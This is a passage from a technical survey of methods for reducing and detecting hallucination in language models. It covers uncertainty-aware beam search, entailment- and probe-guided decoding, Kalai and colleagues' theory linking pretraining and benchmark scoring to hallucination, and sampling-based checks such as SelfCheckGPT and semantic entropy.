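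The penalty also favours leaving things out. Uncertainty is never negative, so each extra token can only add to the penalty, and dropping a doubtful detail is an easy way to improve the score. Sometimes the dropped detail is wrong. At λ = 10, for example, a sentence about Janet Gaynor winning an Academy Award lost the phrase "for his performance in janet gaynor". But a sentence about an Olympic sailor's score also lost the correct information that he competed for the Virgin Islands at the 2008 Games.

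### Other remedies inside beam search

Training and running five models takes a lot of compute, and a 2023 retest of the penalty on dialogue showed no clear gain. Other researchers kept beam search but looked for signs of hallucination that were more specific or took less compute to measure.

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, blocked suspect tokens instead of penalising whole paths. Their example is a BBC article about a football transfer. The summariser called the player "midfielder Scott Graham", although he was a striker named Brian. The article gave neither his first name nor his position, but summaries of transfers usually include both, so the model filled them in. Their decoder, PINOCCHIO, applies eight yes-or-no checks to each candidate token. A token passes if, for example, the entropy is low, the token resembles the part of the article the model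 is weighting most heavily, or it is a very common word. If all the leading candidates fail, the decoder goes back one token and tries again, and after too many failures it produces no summary.

The share of summaries that were fully consistent rose from 28.7% to 42.2% on BBC articles and from 20.9% to 39.6% on descriptions of scientific concepts. But PINOCCHIO produced no summary for about a quarter of the inputs. On the BBC articles, the number of fully consistent summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, so most of the increase in the share came from skipping the hard cases. The number rose more on the scientific descriptions, from about 56 to 82. Fluency fell slightly on both. King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each dataset, and preliminary tests suggested that they would need adjusting for another summariser.

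Van der Poel and colleagues dealt with the same tendency to fall back on common phrases by changing the score at uncertain steps. They trained a separate language model that doesn't see the article. When the summariser's entropy reaches a threshold τ, the score of a token y becomes

log p(y | article, text so far) − λ log p(y | text so far)

At other steps, nothing is subtracted. In the transfer example, "midfielder" is likely after the name of a club whether or not the article mentions it, so its score would fall more than that of a word that is likely only because of the article. The score left after the subtraction is a form of mutual information, which measures how much the article raises the probability of the word. The effect was small. On one automatic measure of factual consistency, the scores of the two summarisers rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and from 0.126 to 0.128, but on another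 they fell from 0.221 to 0.193 and from 0.232 to 0.227. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of article, but they had no human ratings to check this.

Arvind Krishna Sridhar and Erik Visser, in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, add a checking model to the search. Like Maynez and colleagues' classifier, it scores entailment, or whether the summary follows from the article. The model needs complete sentences, so the decoder first finishes each partial summary greedily, scores the result, and mixes that score into the ranking. For an article about a crash involving the tennis player Venus Williams, all five candidates from plain beam search wrongly reported that she had died, so keeping five paths did not prevent the error. The person who had died was a 78-year-old man. With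 the entailment score, the candidates no longer made this mistake.

On 50 summaries, human ratings of faithfulness rose from 3.37 to 3.48 out of 5. Automatic scores were mixed for the BBC articles and mostly worse than those of plain beam search for CNN and Daily Mail articles. In the same human evaluation, PINOCCHIO scored 3.21, below plain beam search, which casts some doubt on how well King and colleagues' gains carry over.

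The last of these remedies uses the model's attention, the weight each earlier token receives when the model predicts the next one. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. They noticed that false descriptions often begin soon after a token, such as a full stop, that later tokens attend to heavily. They suggest that the model is then relying on its own earlier text and neglecting the image, for example by adding cars because it has just mentioned a road. The pattern becomes visible only several tokens later, when the false object may already be in the text. Beam search helps because the decoder can penalise a path at that point and still have others available. If every path shows the pattern, OPERA goes back to the heavily attended token and chooses a different continuation.

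With a model called Shikra, the share of captions containing a false object fell from 50.4% with plain beam search to 36.2%. The penalty alone reduced it to 41.8%, and going back accounted for the rest. The other three models improved less, by between four and nine percentage points. When the models only had to say whether an object was in the picture, the gains were very small, because such short answers give the pattern little chance to develop.

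### What newer work has kept

Most of these remedies come from captioning and summarisation. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that beam search works well when the output's length is fairly predictable. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reused parts of the approach for other purposes.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty no longer always requires several separately trained models. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few for each token. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) uses disagreement among these experts in place of disagreement within an ensemble. It aims to detect hallucinations and does not search for a better text.

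Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, cite Xiao and Wang and still use several models, but they compare finished texts. Minimum Bayes risk decoding produces a set of candidates and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest. A detail that appears in only one candidate makes that candidate less similar to the others. Daheim and colleagues pooled the judgements of four versions of a small Gemma model. On BBC summaries, an automatic consistency score rose to 32.9, from 23.6 for a single model trained by the same method. A single model with ordinary training scored 27.5, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about five points. Another way of combining the same four models scored 27.4, about the same as the single model with ordinary training.

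They also tested whether a program could use low similarity among the candidates as a signal to abstain. With a single model, this worked for sampled candidates but failed completely for candidates from beam search. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) is more favourable to beam search and uses its candidates to improve estimates of a language model's uncertainty.

Other decoders use entropy to decide where to search. Entropy-Tree starts new branches at high-entropy tokens, after filtering out tokens that matter little to the meaning, and *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) adjusts the number of branches according to the entropy. These methods use extra computation at uncertain steps, whereas Xiao and Wang's penalty steers away from them.

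*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) presents the recent method most similar to the early remedies, applied to image descriptions. The decoder samples five continuations of up to 20 tokens at a temperature of 0.5. A small trained classifier, the probe, estimates which object words are false, using attention, the model's confidence, and simple facts such as how late in the caption the word comes. The decoder keeps the continuation with the best score and repeats the process. Zohrabi and colleagues call this beam search, but it keeps only one path after each round, and it depends on random sampling because all five continuations would be identical at temperature zero.

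Compared with ordinary beam search, the method reduced the share of captions with a false object from 25.8% to 15.6% for Qwen3-VL and from 34.6% to 15.0% for InternVL3.5. On an older model, LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 52.0% to 25.2%, while the published figure for OPERA is 44.6%. The captions covered the real objects about as well as before, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. However, generating five continuations takes about five times the computation.

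Zohrabi and colleagues also tried the probe without any search. They let the model write one caption greedily, then had GPT-5 delete the objects that the probe classified as false. This left 12.2% of Qwen3-VL's captions and 16.6% of InternVL3.5's with a false object. The probe did about as well this way as it did when guiding a search.

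## The view that training causes hallucination, whatever the decoder

Uncertainty penalties, entailment scores and probes all choose among texts that are already fairly probable under the model, so they can do little when the true answer is no more probable than the false ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining normally has this result for certain kinds of facts, and that the tests developers use afterwards discourage answers such as "I don't know". Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did the work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature* in April 2026.

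A model can repeat falsehoods from its training data, so Kalai and colleagues assume that the data contains no errors and show that a model fitted to it will still produce some. Their proof has to account for two trivial models that never err. They note in the preprint that one always replies "I don't know" and the other recites training examples word for word. But pretraining aims for a good match to the distribution of text that the examples came from, and neither model achieves that.

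### From writing text to judging it

The proof uses a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, where a program must classify a text as valid or not. The plausible texts consist of a valid set V and a set of errors E, with sizes |V| and |E|. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution p, so they are all valid. The other half are drawn uniformly from E. Random guessing is wrong half the time.

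Any language model can do this task. Write p̂(x) for the probability that the model gives to a text x, and accept the text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the share of test texts that this rule gets wrong, and let err be the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error. Then

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

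Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the loss in that direction, so when δ is large, this simple adjustment would still improve the model.

The proof treats the rule's mistakes above and below the threshold separately:

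- Above the threshold, the mistakes are errors that the rule accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it contributes at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the rule rejects. If they make up a share b of the training distribution, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The model's total probability below the threshold is at least b − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

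Adding the two parts gives the inequality. A model whose probabilities can't separate valid texts from errors will therefore generate errors if δ is small.

### A thousand birthdays

Suppose users ask about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. The model has memorised 800 of the dates from its training data. The other 200 are missing from the training sample, though they exist in the wider body of text it was drawn from. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem that includes prompts, |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the threshold is 1/364.

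For the 200 unknown people, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the correct one. It is wrong on half the test cases for these people, who make up a fifth of the total, so err_iiv is 10%. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 19.5%. The true rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses wrongly 364 times out of 365 for these people.

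The model could also handle the 200 in other ways. In all three cases below, 2·err_iiv is 20% on average:

| Reply about the 200 unknown people | Error rate over all 1,000 (%) | δ (%) | Lower bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date at random | 19.9 | 0 | 19.5 |
| One fixed date per person | 19.9 | 19.9 | None |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20.0 | None |

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which doesn't hallucinate must be badly calibrated in this sense. But a badly calibrated model can still hallucinate, as the middle row shows. A model with a large δ may abstain honestly or bluff, so a loss of calibration after post-training isn't enough to show whether the model has become more truthful.

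### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can count the facts missing from a real training set directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays in further text will belong to people whose birthdays weren't in the sample. They call the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once the singleton rate, sr. For facts with no pattern behind them, and N training examples, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

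err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for the error in estimating from a sample. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion training examples and a δ of zero, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it falls to under 8%, and with ten thousand it gives no guarantee. The bound is the precise form of the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

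The key step in the proof is to treat an unseen birthday as if it were chosen at random after training, since the model has no information about it. The Is-It-Valid rule's expected error rate on that person is then exactly one half, whichever dates it accepts. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate is almost as low as the bound allows. It memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about people it hasn't seen. So the singletons needn't be the facts a model gets wrong, although a real model may forget some of them. Their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data.

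This broadly matches which facts models get right. They rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data, whereas an ordinary person's date of death may appear in only one obituary. Invented references are harder to explain this way. Books and articles are mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

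Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. The coefficients varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

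They also used this to reduce hallucination by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about facts it has seen and leaves less probability for invented ones. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data instead. The paper isn't an entirely independent check on the theory, though. Its published version lists A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology as reviewers, and their initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

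### What a different decoder could change

In the theorem, err is the error rate of text drawn from the model's own distribution, so strictly the theorem covers only plain sampling. A low temperature or a nucleus cut-off changes the distribution, and greedy decoding and beam search don't draw from it at all. One could treat a decoder's output as a new distribution and apply the theorem to that, but pretraining keeps δ small only for the model's own probabilities. A decoder that always returns the same date for each person corresponds to the middle row of the table, where δ is so large that the theorem no longer gives a useful bound.

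The errors remain, however, because a single fixed guess about an unseen birthday is wrong as often as a random one. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a more general version of this point. They start from a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, a forerunner of the current theorem, which showed that calibrated models must hallucinate but left open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid it. Das and Srivastava replace calibration with "innovation", which means only that the model gives some probability to statements absent from its training data. Suppose that at most one in 10,000 unseen statements is true, and that the training data gives no hint as to which. Then there is a 99% chance that at least 99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. If the model spreads this probability over many statements, as in sampling, most of it falls on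 false ones because they are so numerous. Switching to beam search puts it all on one statement, which is almost certainly false.

This is the most direct published criticism of the theory, though a friendly one. It implies that calibration is not the root cause of hallucination. Das and Srivastava also point out that, under its basic assumptions, the 2024 guarantee vanishes once the training set is large enough, which might suggest that more data alone would eliminate hallucination, whereas their own bound doesn't depend on the amount of data.

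All of these results assume that the training data gives no clue about the missing facts, but it often does. A model may not have read what language a particular poet wrote in, but it can make a good guess from where she lived. When a model has partial knowledge, the most likely answer is a better choice than a sampled one. Suppose the probabilities in the birthday example from the start, with June 1 at 0.38, are well calibrated. Returning the most likely answer would then be right 38% of the time. Sampling would be right 27.6% of the time, the sum of the squares of the six probabilities. Greedy decoding, which returns May 1, would be right 27.5% of the time, no better than sampling. If 365 dates were equally likely, all three methods would be right one time in 365.

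Even for a completely unknown fact, the decoder can matter if the model has learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner that, for people absent from its training data, outputs "I don't know" as often as the source text does and otherwise picks a date at random. If the source text abstains 10% of the time, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.1 for an unseen person and each date has about 0.0025. Plain sampling then produces a wrong date roughly 90% of the time. Greedy decoding always abstains, because the first token of "I don't know" is more likely than any single month, and beam search abstains too. For a person in the training data, the learner assigns the right date a probability of 0.9, so greedy decoding and beam search still answer correctly. In this idealised setting, switching from sampling to greedy decoding would remove every hallucination.

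The result is fragile. If only 2% of replies in the source text are "I don't know", that is still the likeliest complete reply, but each of the twelve months is more likely as a first token. Greedy decoding would then name a date, and so would beam search with any width up to 12. The problem is probably worse with real text, because people who don't know a date seldom write anything about it, and those who do write something word it in many ways, which splits the probability. Still, "whatever the decoder" is too strong as a reading of the theory. The decoder can't supply a missing fact, but it can affect how often the model answers "I don't know", provided that training has left enough probability on that answer.

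### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could make a model more likely to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think that common tests discourage this. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none. Some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

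"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which has another model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, the paper suggests that an abstention might get 3 or 4 points as unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and rarely abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

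Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, a model that is right with probability q earns an expected q − (1 − q)L points by answering. This is positive when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so the confidence threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model should always guess, and the question includes an instruction to do so. Given that instruction, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had abstained on some questions that it could have guessed correctly. The instructions for AA-Omniscience are close to this design.

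In the main experiment, run in February 2026, they asked whether open rubrics would make a simple remedy for hallucination look worthwhile. The remedy has a model answer each question twice and then judge whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; if not, it abstains. They tried this with four models on all the SimpleQA questions. Each cell shows the result without the remedy and then with it:

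| Model | Correct, no rubric (%) | Wrong, no rubric (%) | Score, told there is no penalty | Score, told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The error rates follow from the published scores, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share correct minus the share wrong.)

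Without a rubric, the remedy removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it raised every score. However, the gains of one or two points in the no-penalty column come from a different procedure. Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

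The remedy also improves scores when the question doesn't mention the penalty. With an unstated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. An open rubric lets the model respond to the penalty. Without the remedy, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models didn't respond enough to higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

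The experiment used finished models, so it shows how scoring affects which method looks best, not whether a model trained under different scoring would hallucinate less. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the hallucination in current models it explains. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for errors, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary conversation.

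### Other causes in training

Some errors occur because a model is a poor fit for the task, even when the data contains all it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases its only input is "out of", so if the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a modern example, since models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and gets the count right.

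Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't yet know can lower its hallucination rate at first but raise it later, according to Kalai and colleagues' summary of a 2024 paper by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues. A likely reason is that such examples train the model to answer confidently even when it didn't learn the answer in pretraining.

Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. In pretraining, the context for each prediction is real text. When the model writes an answer, the context includes its own earlier tokens, so a false token can lead to contexts that are rare or absent in the training data. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own predictions into the context during training. The decoder influences this kind of error because it picks the first false token. The Is-It-Valid argument doesn't depend on exposure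 bias, and Kalai and colleagues stress that their bound would hold equally for a model that produced whole answers at once.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A separate line of theory concerns what a program can learn from valid examples alone, with no feedback on its mistakes. Results from the 1960s showed that a program can't, in general, work out exactly which language the examples come from. Das and Srivastava recount that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that the program can still learn to produce new examples that are all valid, but it loses breadth by doing so. Suppose a program has seen 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the language might be either the even numbers or the powers of two. It can safely continue with 32 and 64, which are valid either way. If it keeps to such safe choices, it will never write 6, which is valid only if the language is the even numbers. Alkis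 Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) develop this trade-off, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

Beam search and low temperatures also narrow the range of a model's output, by concentrating on likely text. The proofs don't imply that this makes the output valid. A program has to exclude the invalid part of the range, and high probability is only a rough guide to which text is valid.

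Others have made the stronger claim that hallucination is inevitable. A 2024 headline in *Scientific American* read "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and Xu and colleagues argued for the claim that year using the theory of computation. Kalai and colleagues reply in the preprint that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else. This also works for questions that are too hard for any computer, since a model that can't decrypt a message can answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues see no barrier in principle to teaching models to do this in post-training, and Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that it could reduce hallucination to zero.

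The reply refutes the claim that every language model must hallucinate, but the program in the example avoids error by refusing nearly everything, which would make it a poor assistant. A useful model has to answer most of the questions it can answer correctly and decline the others, so it needs some way to tell them apart. Kalai and colleagues point out that this can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

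## The view that repeated sampling helps to catch hallucinations

Asking a model the same question more than once can show whether it has learned the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so a reader could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one. Greedy decoding would have returned the same date every time. In the birthday example from the start, that date is always May 1, while two plain samples agree only 27.6% of the time and five agree about 1%. If the model had learned the date, nearly all its probability would be on that date and the samples would agree too.

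A set of answers is therefore more informative when sampling is random, even though the randomness makes each answer less dependable. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that uses only two answers and abstains if they disagree. Other researchers have used larger sets to judge how far to trust an answer or to choose which answer to return.

### SelfCheckGPT

Early users of ChatGPT could see its text but not its token probabilities, so they couldn't compute entropy. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a check that needs only the text:

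1. The model writes a main answer. In their experiments it did so with beam search, at temperature zero.
2. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. The sentence's score is the average result over the samples, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. In the most accurate one, a language model is asked whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the results are averaged, so a sentence that gets a "no" for 14 of the 20 samples and a "yes" for the rest scores 0.7. Another version needs less computation. It uses an entailment classifier, much as Maynez and colleagues did for summaries, to estimate the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. The version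 that needs the least computation only counts words, and flags a sentence as suspect if it contains a word, such as a place name, that rarely appears in the samples.

The samples take the place of the source document that most questions to a chat model lack.

GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them. The scores below measure how well each method ranks false sentences above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the percentage of sentences that the method is meant to find. The harder test excludes passages that GPT-3 invented entirely, and the method has to find only the sentences that are entirely false.

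| Method | All false sentences | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best measure for each test) | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Samples, counting words | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Samples, entailment classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Samples, language model as judge | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Wikipedia paragraph, language model as judge | 93.6 | 65.3 |

When most of the text was false, checking it against the samples worked about as well as checking it against a real Wikipedia paragraph. In the harder test, the Wikipedia paragraph worked clearly better, so agreement between samples is a weaker substitute for evidence when a passage mixes true and false statements. GPT-3's own probabilities were also a fairly strong signal of hallucination, and they came from the main answer, without any extra samples.

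### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use entropy to measure how much a model's sampled answers disagree. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the claims change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

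Farquhar and colleagues group the sampled answers by meaning and compute entropy over the groups, because entropy over the exact wording would misleadingly treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, given the question, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.

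Suppose ten samples for the birthday question come out as follows:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | −share × log₂(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | "June 1", "June 1", "1 June", "the first of June" | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| May 1 | "May 1", "1 May", "May 1st" | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| May 2 | "May 2", "2 May" | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| July 1 | "July 1" | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 1.85 bits, while entropy over the nine different wordings is 3.12 bits. If the question were about a famous physicist, and the ten answers again came in nine wordings but all meant March 14, entropy over wordings would still be 3.12 bits, but semantic entropy would be zero.

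The model's true entropy over the six possible birthdays was 2.07 bits, so the estimate of 1.85 is a little low. These ten samples missed June 2 and July 2. Small samples often miss rare answers, which makes a model look more certain than it is.

The version in the table only counts answers, so it works without token probabilities. When those are available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

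"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested the method with ten samples per question, on five sets of questions and six 2023 chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless method. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, so it put about one such pair in five in the wrong order. Entropy over wordings rather than meanings reached 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.687.

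Grouping answers by meaning also needs judgement. When one model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A larger limitation is that comparing answers can't reveal an error the model makes every time, as Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement.

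Repeated sampling needs an extra step for long answers. If a model rewrites one sentence of a biography, the new version may be about the person's family instead of their job, and that difference isn't evidence of whether either version is true. Farquhar and colleagues had a program extract 150 claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, then write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program measured semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each one was likely to be true.

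In the question-answering tests, the answer being checked came from a separate run at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. SelfCheckGPT's main answer came from beam search. Both methods use random sampling for the check, so their success doesn't support giving the user a randomly sampled answer.

### Choosing among sampled replies

Once a program has several samples, it can also use them to pick a better answer. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tried this on conversations in which the model receives a short passage and must not go beyond it. Their method, certainty-based response ranking, samples five replies and returns the one with the highest certainty. It leaves the token probabilities alone, unlike samplers that alter them. They measured the certainty of a reply y, with n tokens,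 in two ways:

mean log-probability = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

agreement = Σⱼ Entailment(y, y⁽ʲ⁾)

Dividing by n in the first formula keeps long replies from ranking lower just because they have more tokens. The second formula adds up the estimated probabilities that y and each candidate y⁽ʲ⁾ entail each other. In one example, the passage stated that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. Nucleus sampling produced "He was born in Memphis, Tennessee", while ranking by agreement chose "He was born in Mississippi".

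These are the percentages of faithful replies on FaithDial, the dataset on which they had trained the models:

| Decoding | GPT2-small | T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 66.0 | 99.3 |
| Uncertainty-aware beam search | 65.0 | Not tested |
| Nucleus sampling | 91.2 | 87.7 |
| Nucleus sampling, ranked by agreement | 95.7 | 89.1 |
| Nucleus sampling, ranked by mean log-probability | 97.6 | 95.3 |

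Ranking improved nucleus sampling for both models, and the simpler measure worked better. But whether beam search or sampling was more faithful depended on the model and the dataset. GPT2-small was far more faithful with nucleus sampling, and GPT2-medium and OpenLlama-3B followed the same pattern. T5-base was more faithful with beam search, even when the sampled outputs were ranked. On conversations about films, however, GPT2-small did better with beam search (43.2%) than with plain nucleus sampling (38.3%).

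The GPT2-small column is hard to explain. Among sampled replies, the more probable ones were more faithful, yet beam search, which looks for probable text, was much less faithful than sampling. This may be partly because ordinary beam search ranks replies by total log-probability, which favours short ones. Wan and colleagues wrote their own beam search program, so the result could also partly reflect how that program works.

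An automatic classifier, FaithCritic, judged all the replies, and no human ratings confirm its judgments. On a third dataset, TopicalChat, it rated fewer than 28% of replies faithful for every model and method. Either the models or the classifier performed poorly on unfamiliar conversations.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the second row that controlling uncertainty token by token doesn't reduce hallucination in this task. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because their penalty may have been too weak to change the search much. When they adapted Xiao and Wang's method to dialogue, they set the penalty's weight λ to 0.2, whereas the smallest epistemic weight in the captioning results was 20, though the scales may differ between tasks.

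### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Ranking by agreement is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method that Daheim and colleagues applied to summaries. Researchers first proposed it for machine translation in 2002. With H for the set of candidates and u for a measure of how similar two texts are, its choice is

y* = the y′ in H with the largest Σ_{y in H} u(y, y′)

On this view, any single sample may be unusual, and even the most probable text may be unlike most of what the model would write. A candidate that resembles many others is a safer choice because it won't be far from whichever of them is right.

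The result depends on the similarity measure u. In the example of the ten birthday samples, if u is 1 for the same date and 0 otherwise, the method is a majority vote, and June 1 wins with 4 out of 10. If u instead gives half a point for the same month and half for the same day of the month, June 1 scores 6 points: 4 from its own samples, 1.5 from the three samples of May 1 and 0.5 from July 1. May 1 wins with 6.5, because it also shares a month with the two samples of May 2. Partial credit makes little sense for a birthday, though it does for a translation, where a sentence with one wrong word is still mostly right.

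The method also assumes that the model's distribution is a good guide. Daheim and colleagues relax this assumption by averaging over several models, so that a candidate has to resemble what all of them tend to write. They do this in three ways. With four models and ten candidates from each, comparing every candidate with every other takes 1,600 comparisons, and comparing candidates only within each model takes 400. The third way is to average the models' next-token probabilities and draw a single set of ten candidates from the result, which takes 100 comparisons but requires access to those probabilities. The first two need only text, so they work with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

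Their summarisation results favoured this approach, but the translation results suggest that the source of the candidates matters more. With 40 candidates and 1,600 comparisons in every case, their BLEU scores for translation from English to German were as follows:

| Candidates from | One model | Four separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Beam search | 27.5 | 29.0 |

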